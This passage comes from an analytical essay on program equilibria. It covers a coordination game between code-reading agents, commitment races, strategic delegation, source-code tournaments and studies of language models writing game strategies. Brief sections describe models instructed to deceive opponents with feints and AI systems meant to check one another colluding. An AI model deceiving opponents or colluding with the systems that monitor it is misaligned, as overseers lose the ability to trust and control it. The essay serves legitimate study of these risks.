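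The 2024 theorem doesn't cover this designer, because it assumes the players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but he considers the matter unsettled. He also writes that the set-based program needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally and so "invites exploitation". In the colour game, an A that accepted purple 75% of the time and also offered an unconditional fallback would give a designer a reason to replace an honest partner with a renegotiating rock. The designer's average would rise from 1.5 to 1.75, and A's would fall from 1.5 to 1.

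A designer who is set on purple may also see no point in adding the second stage, since a plain rock and a renegotiating one both bring the designer 1.5 at the highest safe acceptance rates. A can break this tie by changing the rates slightly, such as by accepting purple from plain rocks 74% of the time and from renegotiating ones 49%. A plain rock then brings its designer 1.48, a renegotiating one 1.49 and an honest partner 1.5. A averages 0.74, 1 and 1.5 respectively.

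## Treating the designers as players

In Samin's puzzle, only B has a designer. If A also has a designer, who cares about A's payoffs as B's designer cares about B's, then the two designers are playing a game in which each designer's move is the agent they build.

Suppose the agents can read each other, and a public bit that nobody can influence makes the fair lottery available. Each maker chooses one of three agents:

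- one that insists on its maker's colour
- one that follows the lottery but gives way to an insister
- one that follows the lottery but refuses an insister, by playing its own maker's colour

A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B insists | B gives way | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

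If neither maker randomises, this game has three equilibria: A insists and B gives way, B insists and A gives way, or both refuse. Two agents that give way would also get 1.5 each, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either maker could get 2 by switching to one that insists.

However, giving way weakly dominates refusing, meaning that it is never worse for a maker and sometimes better. Both bring 1.5 against anyone who joins the lottery, but against anyone who insists, giving way brings 1 and refusing brings 0. Yet the fair outcome depends on refusing, since a maker who expects the other agent to give way will insist.

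This makes fairness fragile. If 1% of Bs insist by accident, an A that gives way averages 1.495 and one that refuses averages 1.485, so A's maker has a small reason to switch. The first few makers to switch aren't harmed. But once more than three-quarters of the As a designer might face give way, a purple rock averages more than 1.5 and designers start building them. Accepting 74% of the time instead of always refusing reduces A's loss against a rock from 1 to 0.26, but A's maker would still gain that 0.26 by building an A that always gives way.

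The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the commitment paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one never cooperates. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. When a flexible lawyer meets aggression with aggression, this punishes the other side and is also the best reply. In the colour game, players who punish a rock lower their own payoff.

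The makers can also randomise. If each builds an insister one time in three and an agent that gives way otherwise, neither can gain by changing its own odds. Each then gets an average payoff of 4/3, and the agents clash in one game out of nine.

### Going first

Now let A's maker finish first, and let the designer read A and respond.

| A's design | Designer's best reply | A's average | Designer's average |
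|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on green | Match green | 2 | 1 |
| Follow the lottery, refuse insisters | Follow the lottery | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Follow the lottery, give way to insisters | Insist on purple | 1 | 2 |

A's maker does best by building A to always play green, and gains from letting the designer read A, because a designer who knows that A will play green can only choose between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0. Like any green rock, this A has the no-gain guarantee, but it never offers anybody a fair split.

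A Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first, with the other player watching. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) points out that a leader who can commit to a random mixture of moves does at least as well as in her favourite equilibrium, because she can commit to her own part in that equilibrium. This assumes that the follower breaks ties in her favour. A leader who must commit to one definite move may do worse, and in matching pennies she would lose every time. In the colour game a definite move is enough, because green gives A the highest possible payoff.

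The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a player in a negotiation can gain from an irreversible commitment. A player can make such a commitment by handing the game to an agent with instructions that nobody can revoke. Bastianello and Ismail write in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) that Schelling didn't make entirely clear whether the players move at the same time or in turn.

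In Bastianello and Ismail's own model, the players move at the same time, and each submits a rule for responding to every move the other could make. If no outcome fits both rules, or several do but none of them is best for both players, the players get the worst payoff. In the colour game, two agents that each promise to match the other would therefore get nothing, since both-green and both-purple fit their promises. To prove that an equilibrium always exists, Bastianello and Ismail have one player give its best response to every move, and the other choose the move that earns it the most given those responses. In the colour game, this produces an A that gives way and a purple rock.

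Insisting on green works only if B's designer has read A and prefers green to a clash. Suppose that 70 of 100 counterparts have designers who read A and built agents that accept green, while the other 30 have designers who never saw A and built agents that refuse insisters. A averages 1.4 if it insists on green, compared with 1.5 if it follows the lottery and refuses insisters. Insisting does better only if more than 75 of the 100 counterparts accept green.

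### Commitment races

If going first is an advantage, both designers will try to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the resulting contest among agents he calls consequentialists. These agents choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, and don't care whether somebody created their options to exploit them. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

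According to Kokotajlo, whether an agent goes first depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent can go first without acting earlier by the clock. An A that gives way to rocks lets B go first, even if A is years older, because its choice depends on what it reads in B's code. An A that insists on green goes first even if it reads B's code, because nothing in that code can change its move.

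Two consequentialists in this race would both be better off if they learned more about each other first, but each gains individually by committing early, before it has thought things through. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define a fair share slightly differently. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that this is a big problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

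Yudkowsky replied that races only occur between agents who act foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. If A accepts unfair demands rarely enough, nobody gains by committing to one early. Kokotajlo agreed that a sensible agent would do something like this, but he doubted that every AI system would be so sensible, since under the standard theories of rational choice a player makes the best reply to whatever it faces. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory and thought the solution might just be for everyone to race as cleverly as possible. Yudkowsky accepted that he had described properties a solution should have but had not derived one.

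Another reply was that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. An A that follows the public bit without reading B is similarly blindfolded. A designer who knows this won't build a purple rock to play against A, but A does badly against any rock it does meet. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, because the other driver can see it.

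*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) applied a similar idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposed that each side settle its own commitment before simulating the other. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal keeps the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

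In a later comment, Kokotajlo added that the temptation to race depends on whom an agent expects to meet. It is strong among consequentialists, but if many agents have defences against exploitation, an aggressive commitment mostly leads to damaging fights. In the mix of 70 and 30 counterparts above, defences are common enough that A's maker does better not to race.

### Delegates with other goals

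Economists studied a version of the designers' game long before anyone proposed playing it with programs. Companies hire managers and clients hire lawyers to act for them, and a principal (whoever does the hiring) can sometimes gain by giving the agent instructions or goals that differ from the principal's own. The principal's gain depends heavily on what the other side can see.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, assume that everyone knows the contract each principal has signed with its agent. They show that any efficient outcome of the original game can then become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between agents. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't rely on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.) A program that the other side can read works much like an observable contract. But both-green and both-purple are efficient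 outcomes of the colour game, so either designer could be the one who gets 2.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract outsiders can't see has no commitment effect on Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold. Everybody must know that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and the principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. For the colour game, this suggests that a designer gains nothing by building a purple rock if A can't read B. A might still play purple because it expects B to, but it would have the same reason to do so if the designer were playing in person. Katz thinks his conditions will typically fail in practice. When they do, terms that a principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk can also commit the agent.

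A hidden contract may also matter if the other side can see that somebody has hired an agent. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which player 1 makes player 2 one of two offers. The low offer gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, and the high offer does the reverse. If player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept a low offer, so player 1 makes one.

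Suppose player 2 can hire an agent under a tough contract, which pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes the high offer. If player 1 sees the agent but not the contract, the high offer is still better if the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that player 1 should conclude that the contract is tough, because player 2 would have no reason to pay for an agent who accepts low offers. Their argument applies when only one side can hire an agent and nobody rewrites the contract after play begins. Samin's A can't draw a similar conclusion, because everybody in a game between programs has to send a program, whatever their intentions.

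A principal might also announce one contract and secretly replace it with another. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, find that a public announcement can still commit an agent in some games, depending on how the agents' actions interact and how each agent's actions affect the other side's principal. A designer could likewise publish one B and run another, so A needs to read the B that will play.

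*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) studies an agent's goals instead of its instructions. It assumes that opponents can see these goals, and shows that in almost every game, almost any kind of distortion, such as spite, altruism or overconfidence, benefits a player if its direction and size are right. A small distortion moves the player only slightly away from its best choice, so it barely lowers the player's payoff directly. But it also changes how the opponent plays, and that effect is usually large enough to matter.

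One of their examples resembles competition between two firms. Suppose each firm's profit is its output multiplied by a margin, and the margin is 15 minus its own output minus half of its rival's. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 6 and earns 36. Now suppose one firm hires a slightly overconfident manager, who produces 6.1. If the rival kept producing 6, the firm's profit would fall by 0.01. But the rival knows what the manager is like and cuts its output to 5.975, so the firm earns about 36.07.

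The other firm has the same incentive. Heifetz and colleagues report that if the more profitable types spread, both sides settle at a fixed level of overconfidence. With the numbers above, each firm would then produce about 6.32 and earn about 34.9, less than it earned when neither was overconfident.

Their theorem doesn't cover the colour game, because it requires a continuous range of choices and an equilibrium inside that range. With only two colours, a small distortion of B's goals changes nothing. If B values both-green at 0.9 instead of 1, it still plays green with an A that insists on green. To change B's behaviour towards that A, the designer would have to distort B's goals so much that B prefers a clash to both-green.

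Whether distorted preferences survive can also depend on whether opponents can observe them. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which undistorted preferences are stable if opponents can't observe them at all. In their own example, distortions survive even if each side observes the other's preferences with some noise.

If A can read B's code, B's designer therefore has a reason to give B goals that differ from the designer's own. A may learn exactly what B wants and still be wrong about what the designer wants. Under the partial-acceptance rule, the safe rate depends on what the designer gains or loses from a clash. Suppose A infers those payoffs from B's stated goals, and the designer builds a purple rock that values a clash at −100. A would calculate a safe acceptance rate of 101.5/102, or about 99.5%. If A accepted at that rate, the designer would average 1.99, because a clash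 is really worth 0 to the designer.

### Ignoring commitments aimed at A

A might disregard any commitment that somebody made only to exploit A's response, much as Samin would have a driver hold firm against boulders that somebody put in the way. A designer who foresees this has no reason to build a B that makes such a commitment, so A would rarely have to disregard one. But A can't tell which commitments these are, because B's code doesn't show why somebody wrote it.

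Whether A does better by refusing depends on how many designers would respond to that policy. Suppose a fraction p of designers would switch to the fair lottery if they read that A refuses rocks, and the rest would build purple rocks anyway. A then averages 1.5p by refusing. If A gives way, every designer insists on purple and A always gets 1, so refusing is better only if p is above two-thirds. If A instead accepts purple just under three-quarters of the time, it does better than giving way as long as p is above about one-third.

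Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a test for exploitation and a near-absolute rule against any action that the test flags. A designer who can read the test could search for a B that exploits A without triggering the test. Kokotajlo replied that the test can also count the results of any such search as exploitation, so the agent is vulnerable only if it doesn't know that somebody has simulated it. But Samin's A meets that condition because it doesn't know whether B's designer ever read its code.

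B's designer could also turn the argument against A and claim the right to ignore A's policy of refusing, since that policy is itself a commitment meant to change what designers do. A could reply that refusing is meant to produce an even split, while insisting is meant to get 2 for one side. That reply works only if both sides accept the even lottery as the standard.

### Agreeing before anybody writes an agent

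The designers can avoid much of this if they talk before either writes an agent. They could build a single agent to act for both, or agree on the exact pair of agents they will submit. Under a looser agreement, each designer would write their own agent, and the two would settle only how the agents choose an outcome in the most serious disputes.

In the colour game, a looser agreement would specify the public bit, which colour 0 stands for, and what each agent does when the other breaks the agreement. The makers need the last part because if they agree on the lottery but submit agents that give way, either maker can get 2 by submitting an insister instead. If their agents refuse to give way to insisters, a maker who breaks the agreement gets 0 instead of 1.5, so neither has to trust the other's promise.

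Designers may also have to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Suppose A can't read B, and B demands purple. B is either a rock, which always plays purple, or a bluffer, which will play green if A holds out. A gets 1 if it gives way. If it holds out, it gets 2 against a bluffer and 0 against a rock, so it should give way if it thinks the chance of a rock is above 50%. If B's designer believes that A puts this chance at 60%, the designer will build a rock. But if A actually puts it at 40%, A will hold out and both agents will get 0.

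This clash happens only because the designer is wrong about A's belief. If both sides knew the figure was 60%, A would give way, and if both knew it was 40%, the designer wouldn't build the rock. The agents can't solve this by reporting their beliefs, because A would gain by claiming to think rocks are rare. Their makers could instead agree in advance on a method for calculating the figure from evidence that both agents can see.

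Without such an agreement, even careful makers can produce agents that clash. Two AI companies could each train a group of agents until its members share fairly with each other, but the two groups might settle on different conventions. Each group would pass its own company's tests, so the problem would appear only when agents from different groups met.

Agreements like these require makers who can communicate. In Samin's example of acausal trade, they can't, and his A has no maker. A could only guess what two makers would have agreed on, and B's designer would have to make the same guess and be willing to abide by it.

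## What happened when such programs were written and played

Designers who can't agree in advance have to guess what the others will build. In 2013, 21 people did this for a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong. The organiser published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013). Each entrant wrote one program, which received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Every program played every other program once.

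The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time. But each program played only 20 games, so luck mattered a lot. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the original runners-up dropped to sixth and seventh place.

| Author | What the program did | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
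|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponents, but defected in every game of the original run | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponents and set a trap for other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
| Three authors | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

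Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1, while Quinn's program got 1 either way. The delay was worth adding only because the tournament ranked the entrants. One commenter complained that a prize for first place had turned the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, in which hurting a rival is as good as helping yourself. Samin's designer, who wants a purple sky, would gain nothing from the delay.

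### Writing for the opponents they expected

Entrants could discuss their plans beforehand but didn't have to publish their code, so they wrote for the opponents they expected. One read the discussion, saw people trying to secure mutual cooperation rather than exploit the gullible, and entered a program that always cooperated. Another privately simulated the tournament with many of the proposed strategies and found that unconditional cooperation did fairly well. Both were wrong about the field, and their programs finished near the bottom in the reruns.

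BloodyShrimp expected many "mimic" programs, which simulate the opponent playing against a slightly altered copy of the mimic. The alteration often changes the length of the code, so BloodyShrimp's program checked for such a change and defected when it found one. It exploited several opponents, but most were simpler programs. BloodyShrimp had expected to exploit some of those too, but not so many.

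The program that came last checked whether its opponent's code contained the word "quine", the name for a program that prints its own text. Programs that simulate each other often use quines. Selbram's program contained the word, so the last-placed program cooperated with it, but selbram's program defected. Oesterheld told Filan that checks like this made the contest "a little bit kind of nonsense", because they had little to do with the strategic problem.

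One entrant also used deceit. They announced before the deadline that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but they submitted one that defected against exactly those programs. Samin's A is better protected against this because it reads B's code rather than a description of it.

Another entrant, nshepperd, wrote a relative of PrudentBot, the proof-based program that cooperates with FairBot but not with pushovers. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. A theorem about a mechanism doesn't protect an A whose author makes a mistake in the code.

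So the tournament provides little evidence about a designer who has read A. It does suggest that people predict their opponents' code badly when they can't see it, even after weeks of talking to the people writing it.

### Passwords and side bets

Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. The entries were JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, and people could bet on which would win. Entrants posted their programs as answers in the betting market, so later entrants could apparently read many of the earlier ones before writing their own, although at least one entry was private.

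According to Filan, many entrants had their programs look for a string of characters that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". The program cooperated if the opponent's code contained the string and defected otherwise. Filan noted that this doesn't quite make sense if you think about it hard. A program can contain the string without acting on it, for instance in a comment. Still, he thought a simple check was better than nothing for entrants who couldn't fit a cleverer one into such a short program.

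In the colour game, the equivalent would be an A that follows the fair bit whenever B's code contains a promise to do the same. A designer who had read A would copy that promise into a purple rock.

Each person could enter up to three programs. Filan realised only afterwards that he should have written two that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else, and then bet on the third. This is a problem for any A that tries to work out a designer's incentives from the game's payoffs, because the two helpers would have looked like poor entries and their code would not have shown the bet that made them worth writing.

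In a further contest, described in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament*, programs played the game repeatedly. Each program received both source codes, the history of moves and a function for simulating the opponent. Programs from the first round stayed in the second as opponents, but their scores no longer counted. This comes closer to Samin's puzzle, because anyone who had seen the old programs could write a new one to beat them, and nobody could rewrite the old ones in reply. However, a new entry had to do well against a whole field, not just one A.

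All of these contests used the prisoner's dilemma. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* proposes a contest in a different game, where entrants write their strategies in ordinary language and everyone can see them.

### Language models as designers

A tournament with 21 entries is small, and language models can write and rewrite programs much faster than people can. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from an existing library and asked 12 models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an unconditional cooperator.

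The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time, so it wasn't just relying on helpful names. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But the test was also easy in an important respect, because the people who wrote the 239 strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader. An A that misjudged even one honest partner in six would lose a good deal, and a designer would look for the cases it misjudges.

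Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of the model Kimi K2 each write a Python program. The programs played ten rounds against each other, and the models could then rewrite them. A run consisted of ten such cycles, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Players earn a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two points when their opponent takes one.

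The researchers gave the models one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deception or exploitation, or maximise it and deceive where that helps. Models with the third instruction made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game. The models told to avoid deception wrote many countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly.

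This result may not carry over to A's situation, because the order of moves was different. Before writing, each model could read the program its opponent had used in the previous cycle. But the opponent could be rewriting that program at the same time, so a trick aimed at the old version might miss the new one. Samin's designer has a fixed target. Deception may have failed here because the target was moving, because of one model's limits, or because deception is hard in these games, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

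In reviewing earlier work, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention MLGym, a benchmark in which models write code for several games, including the battle of the sexes (the usual name for the colour game). The opponents are simple fixed programs that move at random. A model can therefore write for a known kind of opponent in the relevant game, but the opponent doesn't read the model's code, so there is no procedure to rig.

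### When programs see only part of each other

In most real encounters, A would see something between B's full code and nothing. Duclaux and colleagues studied this for the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed set of eight programs. Two ignore the opponent, one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Four run the opponent against test programs and respond to what it does. The other two, DupocBot and CupodBot, search for proofs. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

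Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a list of probabilities, one for each of the eight programs that the opponent might be. The probabilities are highest for the true program and those most similar to it. The researchers measured similarity in two ways:

- by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently
- by text, counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's

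They also varied transparency, which is how sharply the probabilities pointed to the true program. At 0, the list revealed nothing, and at 1, it identified the opponent. Each program also had a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if the list gave at least an 80% chance to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were.

For each setting, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the result of every pairing and used an exact algorithm to find all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, they used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They ran the model from 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs.

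With full transparency, all 1,000 populations ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. With less transparency, there was a sharp threshold. At a caution of 0.8 and with similarity measured by behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

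| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity by behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity by text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended with every member defecting. In a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling, and pairs cooperated about 20% of the time.

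The figures above assume that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find. The outcomes of a few pairings depend on how long these proofs must be, which is unsettled. If the programs can find the proofs, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check on one another. Cooperation between such systems would be collusion, so the result suggests to them that limiting what the systems can learn about each other may help. For A, the same result has the opposite implication, because A wants to cooperate and would like B to be as readable as possible.

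I would be wary of carrying the thresholds over to Samin's puzzle, though.

Nobody wrote a new program to look like a trusted one, but some existing programs, such as DupocBot and CupodBot, have very similar texts and make opposite moves when they meet. A designer who knew that A judged B by its resemblance to trusted programs would look for more pairs like this.

The colour game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma when the programs can't see each other, because both-green and both-purple are still equilibria. More transparency might help A and B share fairly, but it might equally help a designer find out that A gives way.

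In one variation, Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with everyone except the one program it targets. One troll defects against DupocBot but cooperates with unconditional defectors, which hurts DupocBot and helps the defectors. Under full transparency, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation, but some spent a very long time near universal defection.

The troll doesn't profit from this, because DupocBot defects in return and both get 0. In the colour game, A can stop a purple rock from gaining only by losing out itself, so DupocBot's resilience is weak evidence about that game.

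### A test with a fixed A

In the missing experiment, researchers would write an A for the colour game, publish its code, promise not to change it, and pay people or language models to write the B that earns the most against it. An honest partner averages 1.5 against each A below, so any B that averages more has gained from clever design.

| Published A | Best B, in theory | Its average |
|---|---|---|
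| Hashes both programs and follows the bit | One reworded until the bit is purple | 2 |
| Follows a public bit, but gives way to rocks | A purple rock | 2 |
| Follows a public bit, but accepts purple from rocks 74% of the time | An honest partner | 1.5 |
| Follows a public bit whatever B does | An honest partner | 1.5 |

The organisers should pay authors in proportion to B's average payoff, because a prize for first place would reward tricks like Quinn's delay. Side bets would have to be banned. The public bit and A's private random bits must not exist until all the entries are in. A second group of authors should write their programs without seeing A, because comparing the two groups would show how much it helps to read A.

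Some of the differences are small. Against the A that accepts purple 74% of the time, a rock averages 1.48, only 0.02 less than an honest partner does. Measuring the rock's average with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 30,000 games, which programs this short can play quickly.

A's average depends on the share of designers who would bother to search for a favourable hash. We can't calculate that share, or the share who would insist on purple even when an honest B scores slightly higher, so we need an experiment to measure both. The test would also catch mistakes like nshepperd's, because a B that reliably averaged more than 1.5 against either of the last two As would reveal a flaw in the code or in the argument behind it.
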